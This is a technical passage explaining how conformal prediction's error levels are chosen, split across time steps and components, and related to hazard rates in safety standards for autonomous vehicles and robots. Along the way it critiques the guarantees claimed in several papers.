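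Luo and colleagues argue that the average is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one near-collision. The 5% already includes the chance of an unlucky calibration set. Luo and colleagues concede that the average may be less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because the warning failures could be correlated. Even if the dangerous situations are independent, all the cars share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration set could leave the whole fleet with a miss rate of, say, 10% until someone recalibrates it.

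The two groups also overstate how many cases the guarantee for one calibration set requires. Luo and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of 1/δ² cases, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that does not account for how little the count of misses varies when misses are rare. For β = 0.05, this bound gives about 600 cases at δ = 0.05 and 1.5 million at δ = 0.001, whereas the exact binomial calculation gives 59 and 2,995. Vovk, who derives both versions, calls the one from Hoeffding's inequality "somewhat crude". An engineer needs many more than 59 cases to show that a system meets a 5% limit if its true miss rate is 4.5%, but a designer who can choose a cautious threshold can avoid that situation.

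Farid and colleagues describe reducing the share of bad conformal predictors as "non-trivial", but Vovk's result means that a method that sets a single threshold only needs to be run at a stricter level. Their own task is harder because they train a neural network to predict failures and bound its error. For a drone that dodges obstacles, they used 20,000 simulated environments and bounded the share of wrong predictions at 12.8%. The actual share in simulation was 10.1%. They acknowledge that they might need very large samples for a control system that succeeds 99.9% of the time, because it produces so few failures to learn from.

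Designers still use very small calibration sets. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had people watch a robot and stop it when it became unsafe, and aimed to learn from about 25 such stops. Their method warns when the robot's state is close to one of the recorded unsafe states. It uses the same examples to build and calibrate the warning region, so none have to be held out. With 25 examples, the smallest useful δ is still 1/26, or 3.8%, and the guarantee again holds on average.

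### A comparison on reachable sets

Control engineers face the same choice when they estimate a reachable set, the states a system can reach within a given time. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three ways of attaching a two-number guarantee to such a set. The comparison uses a simulated chaotic oscillator and β = 10⁻⁹.

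Dietrich and colleagues used conformal prediction and scenario optimization to adjust an initial estimate of the set, each with 1,047 samples and a level of 0.05. Conformal prediction reduced the set's volume by 3.2 units and scenario optimization by 0.2. But the conformal set had a weaker guarantee, because they had chosen the sample size to keep coverage within five percentage points of 95%. Keeping it within half a percentage point would take 72,347 samples. They conclude that conformal prediction needs more data for this type of guarantee, and recommend the other methods when an engineer wants it.

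Dietrich and colleagues' conclusion depends on running conformal prediction at a level of exactly 0.05. Both methods pick a threshold from the same sorted list of scores. At that level, conformal prediction leaves 51 of the 1,047 samples outside the set, while scenario optimization leaves out 6. If conformal prediction were run at 7/1,048, it would also leave out 6 and produce the same set, with the same guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues also prove that the two methods give identical sets when their parameters match. 405 samples are enough to guarantee at least 95% coverage at β = 10⁻⁹ (see the table above). The 72,347 samples also ensure that coverage is not much higher than 95%, which keeps the set from being larger than necessary.

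The third method, holdout testing, leaves the set unchanged and counts how many fresh samples fall outside it. With 1,500 samples, it bounded the miss rate at 2.3% on average, compared with 2.8% for conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. Conformal prediction needs a level fixed in advance, but Dietrich and colleagues had set it using the observed number of misses. They therefore needed a bound that holds for every possible number of misses at once, which made the conformal bound looser.

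### Going beyond the largest recorded error

When δ is far below 1/n, a designer can still get a finite region by assuming something about the tail of the score distribution. Pasche and colleagues developed a method for this, which they call extreme conformal prediction:

1. Train a forecaster and compute the calibration scores as usual.
2. Pick a high threshold u, such as the score that 5% of calibration cases exceed, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above it. The fit provides the scale s and the tail parameter ξ in the formula for C given in the previous section.
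3. Split δ into two parts, δ₁ and δ₂, such that (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ≥ 1 − δ. Using δ/2 for each is one way to do this.
4. Use the fitted tail to compute a confidence interval for the (1 − δ₁)-quantile of the scores, with confidence 1 − δ₂. Take its upper end as C.

If the interval is valid, its upper end lies at or above the true quantile with probability at least 1 − δ₂. When it does, a new score stays within C with probability at least 1 − δ₁. Multiplying the two probabilities gives overall coverage of at least 1 − δ. Hulsman's bound uses the same arithmetic, with β in place of δ₂.

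Using the fitted quantile alone as C would be risky because small errors in ξ have large effects this far into the tail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration cases lie above u and the true ξ is 0.25, so the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.18. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula puts C about 30s above u if the estimate is exactly right. The distance falls to 12s if the estimate is one standard error too low and rises to 88s if it is one standard error too high.

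The method replaces the distribution-free guarantee with several assumptions. Scores above u must closely follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Theory supports this only in the limit, as u approaches the top of the distribution, and only for distributions whose tails meet a certain condition. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reports that most well-known distributions meet it. Even then, the condition does not determine how high u has to be. The confidence interval must also be valid, and the usual ways of computing one become exact only in the limit, as the number of scores above u grows. Finally, the same tail must continue beyond the data. The camera fault described earlier would break this assumption, since 1,000 ordinary forecasts contain no trace of it. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no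 finite-sample guarantee, and explain that no method can have one this far beyond the data without extra assumptions.

### Tests in simulation and on a river

Pasche and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with calibration sets of 1,000, about 3,160 and 10,000 cases. They used values of δ from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁵ and repeated each experiment 100 times. Standard split conformal prediction gave infinite intervals for most of these combinations, because a finite interval at δ = 10⁻⁵, for example, requires at least 99,999 calibration cases.

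They compared several ways of computing the interval in step 4. The most cautious, called profile likelihood, keeps every value of the quantile that fits the observed scores reasonably well. Profile likelihood met the coverage target on average in every setting when the forecaster was perfect. When the forecaster was a realistic neural network, the method fell slightly short in one setting, with 10,000 cases and δ = 10⁻⁵. Using the fitted quantile without an interval often gave too little coverage when the calibration set and δ were both small.

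With little data, however, the computation often failed. For 1,000 cases and δ = 10⁻⁵, the software had to compute a profile-likelihood interval with 99.9995% confidence from 50 scores, and it could not find the upper end in 85% of repetitions. The failure rate was at most 2% with about 3,160 cases and zero with 10,000. Pasche and colleagues suggest changing u slightly when the computation fails, or switching to the bootstrap, which recomputes the quantile on many resampled versions of the data. The bootstrap always gave a finite answer, but its coverage was slightly too low for the smallest δ.

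The method can also be too cautious. When the simulated errors were Gaussian, all the versions with a confidence interval covered more than necessary. A designer then gets larger regions and can't tell from the calibration data alone how much of the extra size was needed.

The second test used flow records for the river Aare in Bern, where floods have caused some of Switzerland's most expensive damage. Pasche and colleagues trained several models to predict an upper limit for the next day's average flow from rainfall and upstream flow over the previous ten days. They trained the models on data from before 1951, calibrated them on the next 10 years, and tested the limits on the following 38. Because high flows are more common in late spring and summer, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year as the day being forecast.

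For δ = 10⁻⁴, standard conformal prediction gave infinite limits because ten years of daily data cover only about 3,650 days, too few for a finite limit. At some larger values of δ, its limits were finite, but the river exceeded them too often. The extreme version gave finite limits at every level, and the river exceeded them no more often than δ allowed for every forecasting model.

This is good evidence for the moderate levels but weak evidence for the strictest one. At δ = 10⁻⁴, a correct method should average about 1.4 misses in 38 years. If days were independent, a method with twice that miss rate would still have a 24% chance of at most one miss. Pasche and colleagues left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much. A flood warning system calibrated on data from the 1950s would have had to keep working through that change.

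## How is the level divided when many predictions must all be right?

A car that makes 20 forecasts while crossing a junction needs all 20 circles to be right, because one miss at the wrong moment can break the half-metre rule. If each circle has a failure probability of 5%, the share of crossings free of misses is only 36% when the misses are independent, but 95% when all 20 circles miss on the same crossings. The designer usually doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, so a guarantee for the whole crossing has to hold in both.

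### Dividing δ by the number of steps

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The sum counts a crossing with three misses three times, so it can only be too high. This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. For T steps,

P(at least one miss) ≤ P(miss at step 1) + … + P(miss at step T).

If the region at each step has a failure probability of δ/T, the right-hand side is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, the failure probability at each step is 0.25%.

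The region constant C for each step must now come from the (1 − δ/T)-quantile of the scores, which is further out in the tail. The table shows the effect for a mission-level δ of 0.05. The middle columns give the radius as a multiple of the single-step radius, using the earlier formulas for C. The last column gives the minimum number of calibration journeys needed for C to be finite, which is T/δ − 1.

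| Steps T | Level per step | Gaussian errors | Exponential errors | Power law, ξ = 1/4 | Calibration journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 399 |
| 60 | 0.083% | 1.54 | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1,199 |
| 600 | 0.0083% | 1.77 | 3.14 | 4.95 | 11,999 |

A car that plans ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute, while one that plans once a second takes 60. The faster planner needs ten times the data and larger circles for the same minute of driving, even though forecasts made a tenth of a second apart have almost the same error.

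It is possible to say exactly how much the union bound overstates the risk. The average number of misses per journey equals the chance that a journey has any, multiplied by the average number in those that do. Rearranged, this gives

P(at least one miss) = (sum of the miss rates at all steps) / (average number of misses in a journey that has any).

When misses are rare and independent, the divisor is close to 1, so the bound is nearly exact. For 20 independent steps, an exact calculation would allow 0.256% per step instead of 0.25%. But if misses come in runs of six steps because the network keeps misjudging the same pedestrian, the true risk is only a sixth of the bound.

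### A planner with a guarantee for the whole mission

Lindemann and colleagues use the union bound to guarantee that a vehicle obeys a safety rule throughout a mission of T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method works as follows:

1. Record many scenes from start to finish. Train the forecaster on some of them and keep n for calibration.
2. For each time t and each later time τ, run the forecaster on every calibration recording up to time t. The score is the distance between the forecast and actual positions at time τ.
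3. Take the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉ as the region constant for that pair of times, C(τ|t). Forecasts further ahead usually have larger constants.
4. While driving, observe the pedestrians at time t and forecast their positions. Then find the cheapest sequence of controls for which every planned state x within the planning horizon satisfies c(x, forecast) ≥ L·C(τ|t).
5. Carry out only the first control, then go back to step 4.

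Control engineers call steps 4 and 5 model predictive control. Each calibration case here is an entire recording. The recordings must be exchangeable, but positions within a recording can depend on each other in any way.

The safety rule is c(x, y) ≥ 0, where x is the vehicle's state and y is the pedestrians' positions. For the half-metre rule, c is the distance between the vehicle and a pedestrian minus 0.5. L is the Lipschitz constant of c, the most that c can change for each metre that y changes. Moving a pedestrian by one metre changes the distance by at most one metre, so L = 1 and the margin is again C + 0.5 metres.

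This constraint makes up for any forecast error that stays inside the region:

c(x, actual position) ≥ c(x, forecast) − L × (forecast error) ≥ L·C − L·C = 0.

The car can therefore break the rule only at a step where the region misses. Since the car carries out only the first control of each plan, only misses by the T one-step-ahead forecasts matter. Each forecast has a failure probability of at most δ/T, so the failure probability for the whole mission is at most δ. The constants for later times help the planner avoid dead ends, but the proof doesn't use them.

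The proof assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step. If this holds in only half of all missions, the failure rate among those missions could be as high as 2δ.

A car could also fix its whole route at the start, using the T regions forecast at time zero. The same guarantee holds, but the regions for later times are large. In simulation, the average penalty for a route, based mainly on speed, was 414 for this approach and 367 for the planner that kept updating.

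### What the two tests showed

The first test used ORCA, a program that simulates people avoiding one another. Lindemann and colleagues generated 4,500 recordings of three pedestrians and used 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. With δ = 0.05 split evenly across T = 20 steps of an eighth of a second, the rank was ⌈2,001 × 0.9975⌉ = 1,996, so each constant left out the four largest calibration errors. In 498 of the 500 test recordings, the pedestrians stayed within all 20 regions predicted at the start. A failure rate of 5% would have meant about 25 failures instead of two, so the result agrees with the theorem and shows how cautious the union bound can be.

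The second test was the junction in the driving simulator CARLA, with four pedestrians walking at random speeds between random points. It used 1,000 recordings for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car broke the safety rule in one of the 100 test missions. Lindemann and colleagues write that this confirms their theorem for δ = 0.05, but they ran a different planner from the one in the theorem.

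Each mission lasted 30 seconds with two plans a second, so it had 60 steps. Lindemann and colleagues divided δ = 0.05 by 30, explaining that they had too few calibration recordings to divide it further. Over 60 steps, the union bound limits the mission failure probability to 60 × 0.05/30 = 0.10, or 10%, not 5%.

The 1,500 recordings were enough, since 60 steps require 1,199. Dividing by 60 would have set each constant to the largest calibration error instead of the second largest. The miss rates calculated from the exact ranks are slightly lower than the nominal levels. The second-largest of 1,500 errors has an average miss rate of 2/1,501, which adds up to 8.0% over 60 steps. The largest would have given 4.0%.

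Two other changes remove the guarantee. For forecasts a given number of steps ahead, the constant varied a little over the mission, and the planner always used the smallest value, so its circle was usually smaller than the calibrated one. Using the largest would have been safe. Lindemann and colleagues also added slack variables, which let the planner violate the distance constraint, with a penalty, when it can't otherwise find a plan. Whenever the planner uses slack, the inequality in the proof may fail. They needed the slack because the planner's simple model did not match the car in CARLA, which also violates the proof's assumption that the car goes exactly where the model predicts.

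With one failure in 100 independent missions, the true failure rate is below 4.7% with 95% confidence. That is fair evidence for a 5% limit at this simulated junction, but it comes from the test, not the theorem. The one-step-ahead regions also held in 99.985% of cases, which is about one miss in 6,700 forecasts, while δ/30 allows one in 600.

The same check shows a larger gap in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) trained a neural network to correct a robot controller's moves so that the robot avoids the prediction regions. They chose δ = 0.01 for runs of 80 steps and calibrated on 1,000 recordings, but dividing 0.01 by 80 requires at least 7,999. With 1,000, the formula in their algorithm selects the score ranked 1,001, which is infinite, so the finite regions they report can't have the stated guarantee. The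 lowest failure probability the union bound can guarantee for a full run with 1,000 recordings is 80/1,001, or 8.0%. Their forecasts looked only seven steps ahead, which would have required only 699 recordings, but the 1% would then cover just the seven steps after a single moment.

In simulations with four other agents, the filter reduced collisions from 49 to 10 in 1,000 runs. Strawn and colleagues note that this rate matches the chosen 1%. As in CARLA, the rate was measured and does not follow from the calibration.

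### One score for the whole journey

Since the guarantee concerns whole journeys, a designer can also give each journey a single score. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, use the largest weighted error over all steps,

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and α_t is its weight. Split conformal prediction on R gives one constant C, and with probability at least 1 − δ a new journey has R ≤ C. This means that every error R_t is at most C/α_t, so the circle at step t has radius C/α_t. The rank argument applies to the journey as a whole, and there is nothing to divide by T. For δ = 0.05, 19 calibration journeys are enough for finite regions, however many steps each has.

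The weights are needed because errors grow with time. With equal weights, the last few steps would determine the maximum, and the first circle would be as large as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues use journeys kept out of the calibration set to choose weights that add up to one and make the (1 − δ)-quantile of R as small as possible. This is a hard optimization problem, but they prove that an easier version has the same optimal value. Solving the easier version took about 0.2 seconds on the pedestrian data.

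They compared this with the union bound at δ = 0.05, using 100 random splits of the data. For ORCA pedestrians over 20 steps, the single score covered 95.6% of whole journeys and the union bound covered 99.5%. For the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%.

The excess coverage shows how strongly misses cluster. In the pedestrian test, the union-bound circle at each step came from the largest of roughly 600 errors, so the miss rates for the 20 steps add up to about 3%. Only 0.55% of journeys had a miss, so those journeys had about six misses each on average. For the jet, the same calculation gives about seven misses in 25 steps.

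How much the regions shrink depends on the tails of the scores. The union bound uses the (1 − δ/T)-quantile at every step. If misses cluster completely, a single score uses only the (1 − δ)-quantile. For 20 steps, the first quantile is 1.41 times the second with Gaussian errors and 2.11 times with the power law in the table. Cleaveland and colleagues found a larger relative reduction for pedestrians than for the jet and suspected that longer tails were the reason. They then plotted both quantiles for each data set and found a much wider gap for the pedestrians. If errors were independent from step to step, using a single score would shrink the regions by almost nothing, whatever the tails.

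Switching from the union bound to the single score also removes a hidden safety margin. With the same δ, the share of pedestrian journeys with a miss rose from 0.55% to 4.4%. A designer who switches and leaves δ at 5% gets smaller circles partly because the system is less safe. Choosing δ = 0.5% with the single score would give about the coverage that the union bound gave unintentionally at 5%. This would need at least 199 calibration journeys, plus some for fitting the weights, compared with 399 for the union bound at 5%.

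The advantage of a single score is larger when the guarantee is about the one calibration set in hand. Calafiore's 2026 paper *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* shows that when a designer combines several regions with such guarantees, both their failure probabilities and their values of β add up. Splitting δ = 0.05 and β = 0.05 equally over 20 steps gives each step δ = β = 0.0025, which requires 2,394 journeys, compared with 59 for a single score.

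Fitting the weights leaves less data for calibration. In the F16 test, Cleaveland and colleagues had 1,000 journeys to divide between the two. When they used 400 for the weights instead of 100, the regions became slightly smaller, but the standard deviation of the coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for the union bound.

Later methods keep the single score but change how it treats the steps. Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, subtract an allowance r_t from the error at each step instead of multiplying the error by a weight. The allowances are the radii of the set of circles with the smallest average radius that contains the required share of the fitting journeys. In four case studies, their regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those of the best earlier method. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a robot planner, uses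 the largest normalized error across all coordinates and steps as its score. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses Cleaveland and colleagues' score to bound where a system with unknown dynamics can go.

A single score covers only the errors used to compute it. Cleaveland and colleagues' version covers the 20 forecasts made at one moment. For a planner that makes a new forecast at every step, the score should be the largest one-step-ahead error over the whole mission, because Lindemann and colleagues' proof uses those errors. A score calibrated on 30-second missions does not cover errors after 30 seconds.

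### Several pedestrians, several components

A scene with N pedestrians and T time steps has N·T circles, and the union bound would give each a failure probability of δ/(N·T). Lindemann and colleagues avoid dividing by N by using the largest error among all pedestrians as the score at each step. This works if deployment scenes resemble the calibration scenes. If calibration scenes had four independent pedestrians and deployment scenes had eight, the miss rate would roughly double. Lindemann and colleagues leave scenes with an arbitrary number of pedestrians to future work.

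Yang and colleagues simulated a robot among 40 obstacles. They divide δ by the number of steps in the forecast but not by the number of obstacles, so their 5% limit applies to each obstacle separately. For all 40 together, the union bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. The real risk to the robot is smaller because many of the obstacles may never come near it, but we can't tell how much smaller from the stated level.

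Components in series can share a budget in the same way. Suppose a designer allows a 1% chance that the detector overlooks somebody, 3% that a forecast misses and 1% that the car strays too far from its path. The chance of at least one failure is then at most 5%, however the failures depend on each other. If they are known to be independent, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 4.93%, which is only slightly lower. It can be much lower when failures tend to coincide. In a four-step prediction example, Calafiore split a total budget of 22% in three different ways, and the actual risk for the whole trajectory was about 6% each time.

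Small shares also require accurate probability estimates. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides δ equally among three risk components and T steps. It describes this split as easy to use but not necessarily efficient. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, each share is 0.083%. The framework subtracts the possible error of its probability estimates from each share, so that error must be below 0.083 percentage points for any of the share to remain.

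Giving each component its own share of the level lets users see where errors come from. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) splits the error of a two-stage system into a part for each stage and builds the interval from both parts. It argues that treating the system as a single black box hides which stage is mainly responsible for the error.

However, calibrating the whole chain with one score can require far less data. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot map a 70 m by 25 m area with its camera and keep a set distance from each type of object, such as 4 m from people and half a metre from trees. Each square metre of the map gets a list of possible labels, and the planner assumes the one that requires the largest distance. For δ = 0.05, a union bound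 over the 1,750 squares would need at least 34,999 calibration environments, even to cover a single moment. They used 50 and gave each environment one score, the worst labelling error over all observed squares, times and routes.

In 61 test environments with a target of 95%, every list contained the true label in 93.4% of environments, and the robot completed its mission safely in 98.4%. The mission success rate was higher because a wrong label does no harm if the robot never comes close to it. When the planner used the mapping software's own probabilities without correcting them, every list contained the true label in only 58% of environments, and 93% of missions succeeded.

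The proof requires the worst error over all possible routes, but Sundarsingh and colleagues checked ten per environment. They also assume that the sensor detects everything within its range and that the planner finds a route if one exists. These assumptions assign none of the allowed failure probability to the sensor or the planner. Similarly, Natraj and colleagues' score for an entire planned path should cover every control sequence that the planner might choose, but they approximate it with ten sequences.

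### Unequal shares

The union bound requires only that the shares add up to δ. A designer could give more to later steps, where forecasts are worse.

With exponential errors of mean b_t at step t, the radius is b_t ln(1/δ_t), and the sum of the radii is smallest when each share δ_t is proportional to b_t. If the mean error grows in proportion to time over 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the best shares rise from 0.024% at the first step to 0.48% at the last. These shares reduce the total radius by only 3% compared with equal shares, but they raise the minimum number of calibration journeys from 399 to 4,199, because that minimum depends on the smallest share.

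Unequal shares help more when only a few steps are tight. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) points out that with a fixed split, a vehicle uses the same shares whether an obstacle is near or far. Its controller instead chooses the shares together with the controls. Suppose a car passes close to a wall at 2 of 20 steps and its sideways error is Gaussian. With equal shares of 0.25%, it needs a margin of 2.81 standard deviations at every step. If the two tight steps get 2.4% each and the other 18 split the remaining 0.2% equally, the margin next to the wall falls to 1.98. The margin rises to 3.69 at the other steps, where the car has room for it.

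This works because a Gaussian model gives a margin for any share the controller picks. With conformal prediction, the designer has to fix the shares in advance, like δ itself. The 18 small shares would also require 8,999 calibration journeys.

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, lower the required confidence linearly from the next step to the end of the planning horizon. They argue that near-term forecasts are more reliable and that requiring high confidence far ahead can leave the planner without a route. Under their theorem for a fixed route, the route's failure probability is at most the sum of the failure probabilities allowed at each step. If the confidence fell from 99% to 90% over 50 steps, this sum would be about 275%, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. To keep the sum at 5%, the confidence could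 fall only from 100% to 99.8%.

The schedule makes more sense for a planner that replaces its plan at every step, which is how Liang and colleagues use it. Lindemann and colleagues' proof uses only the one-step-ahead regions, so the levels for later steps can be as loose as the designer likes, as long as the planner keeps finding routes. The next step still needs a level of δ/T for a guarantee over the whole mission. Liang and colleagues adjust their regions during the drive with a method that controls only the average miss rate over time.

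The level may be better divided by the system's state than by time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that perception errors often depend more on state. For example, a camera that estimates a vehicle's position may do badly in certain places, whenever the vehicle gets there. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore divides the possible states into M zones and gives each δ/M. The bound for a zone has to hold at every step that a journey spends there. If δ is 5%, each of five zones gets 1%, whereas each of 60 steps would get 0.083%. Zones where errors are small also get tight bounds. But the 1% is a share of all journeys, including those that never enter the zone. If only one journey in 200 enters it, the bound could fail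 on every visit and still meet its level.

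## How does a miss rate relate to an accident rate and to safety standards?

Safety standards limit how often a system may fail dangerously per hour of operation, while δ limits the chance of a miss in one prediction or one journey. To compare the two, an engineer converts δ into a hazard rate, the number of times a dangerous state arises per hour. This requires knowing how many predictions the system makes in an hour, what fraction of its misses are dangerous, and what fraction of those are caught by another safeguard.

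### From misses to dangerous failures

For a system that makes R predictions an hour, the hazard rate is

h = R × m × d × u,

where m is the miss rate per prediction, d is the share of misses that are dangerous, and u is the share of dangerous misses that no other safeguard catches. Conformal prediction limits only m, to at most δ on average.

A car that forecasts a pedestrian's position ten times a second makes 36,000 forecasts an hour. With δ = 0.05, it may have 1,800 misses an hour. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, or one in about 11,400 years of continuous driving. If every miss is dangerous and the car has no other safeguard, δ has to be 10⁻⁸/36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

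Split conformal prediction needs about 3.6 trillion calibration forecasts for a δ this small, and a car making ten forecasts a second would take 100 million hours to collect them. Forecasting less often doesn't shorten that time, because a car making one forecast a second needs a tenth as many but collects them a tenth as fast.

Most misses are harmless, so the accident rate is lower than the miss rate. The table shows how much lower it is, and how much further a second safeguard reduces it. The values of d and u are only illustrations.

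| Dangerous share of misses, d | Share no safeguard catches, u | Dangerous failures an hour at δ = 0.05 | δ needed for 10⁻⁸ an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,800 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0018 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000018 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even in the last row, a δ of 5% is 1,800 times too high.

A designer can easily underestimate d, the share of misses that are dangerous, by confusing it with the share of driving that is dangerous. Suppose the overall miss rate is 5%, and one forecast in 10,000 concerns a pedestrian who is about to step in front of the car. If the forecaster misses 5% of these pedestrians too, one miss in 10,000 is dangerous. If it misses half of them, because sudden steps are hard to forecast, one miss in 1,000 is dangerous.

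A dangerous failure that no safeguard catches may still end without an accident. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) gives figures for British trains that passed a stop signal. From 1992 to 2001, just over 200 such events a year could have caused an accident, and four accidents happened in the whole period, or about one per 500 events. Often there was no accident because no other train was in the way. But standards mostly limit the failures themselves, so an engineer cannot count this kind of luck towards meeting them.

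### Misses that come together

The average number of misses an hour is R × m, however the misses depend on each other. Correlation matters for d and u.

A planner that gets a new forecast every tenth of a second can usually recover from a single miss. Suppose only ten misses in a row are dangerous. With a δ of 5% and independent misses, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. The car would have about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ such runs an hour, which meets the limit of 10⁻⁸. But if the network keeps mispredicting the same pedestrian and misses come in runs of 60, the 1,800 misses an hour form 30 dangerous runs, more than eight billion times as many. The second case is more realistic, since misses clustered strongly in Cleaveland and colleagues' tests.

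Redundant sensors have the same weakness. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian about once in a million. If 1% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as thick fog, both miss the same pedestrian about 11 times in a million. The shared cause then accounts for nearly all joint failures, so making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce them only about elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold if failures were independent.

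The British safety regulator HSE calls for such common-mode failures in industrial control systems to be carefully prevented through diverse technology, physical separation, and independent power and other utilities. In learned models, training data can also be a common cause of failure. Two networks trained on the same daytime images may both fail at night, even if different teams built them.

### The numbers in the standards

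IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to a summary by the manufacturer PR electronics, a SIL 4 function in frequent or continuous use may have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Each lower level allows ten times more, up to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1. HSE says 10⁻⁹ is the lowest rate anyone may claim for such a system.

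For functions needed no more than about once a year, the standard instead limits the chance of failure each time they are needed, from below 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4 to below 10⁻¹ for SIL 1. This is closer to how some conformal systems use δ, such as Luo and colleagues' warning system, where δ is the chance that an unsafe situation gets no warning. A δ of 5% would fall within the SIL 1 band if a driver needed the warning at most once a year. The designer would still have to meet the standard's requirements for developing and checking the system.

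Railway standards use the same hourly bands for tolerable hazard rates or tolerable functional failure rates. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) adds two design targets for electronic systems. The target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. A less demanding target, which gives credit for a low u, is acceptable only if the applicant shows that barriers outside the system provide the same level of safety.

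EU aviation law, as reproduced by EU Monitor, requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe unless the failure is "extremely improbable". Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, puts this at about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour.

For cars, ISO 26262 grades hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. For the strictest grade, ASIL D, the target rate for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ an hour. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by a function's limitations rather than by a fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. It sets no universal numerical target, so the developer has to choose and justify an acceptance criterion, then derive from it how much testing to do.

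| Text | What the number limits | Limit | Does the calculation include a learned model's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | Dangerous failures in continuous use | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ an hour | No, only random hardware faults |
| Railway standards, SIL 4 | Unsafe failures of a function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ an hour | No, only random faults |
| EU railway regulation | Failures that could kill many people | 10⁻⁹ an hour | No, development processes cover design faults |
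| EU railway regulation | Failures that could kill at least one person | 10⁻⁷ an hour | No, as above |
| EASA guidance | Catastrophic failure conditions | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | No, development processes cover design errors |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Random hardware failures | 10⁻⁸ an hour | No |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a function's own limits | The developer's choice | Yes |

### Random faults and design faults

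A resistor burning out is a random fault, and engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of similar parts. A programming mistake is a systematic fault. It causes systematic failures, which the European Commission defines as failures that occur repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. A trained network's misses fit this definition because a network with fixed weights makes the same error every time it receives the same image.

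Under EN 50126, the main railway standard, engineers count only random failures when they show that a system meets its numerical target. For systematic faults, the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing, which become stricter at higher SILs. The numerical calculation leaves out a network's misses, so a 5% miss rate does not breach the target, and an engineer cannot show compliance with SIL 4 by calibrating the network to a very small δ.

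Short gives a good reason for comparing the numbers anyway. If systematic failures occur more often than the target allows, the system lacks the safety that the number stands for and that buyers of a SIL 4 system expect. Short also argues that the distinction between systematic and random failures is partly about what people know. An operator who is unaware of a design fault can't tell when it will cause a failure, so the failure looks as random as a burnt-out resistor. A conformal miss rate describes this situation well, because the network's weaknesses are fixed but which case comes next is random.

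### How safe is safe enough?

The numerical limits come from broader principles about acceptable risk. A draft safety guide from the British standards body BSI has an annex on three of them, abbreviated ALARP, GAME and MEM.

ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", is a British principle that requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The designer therefore has to justify any value of δ, however small, by showing that a smaller one would require too much data or money, or block too many routes. The next section covers how to weigh these drawbacks.

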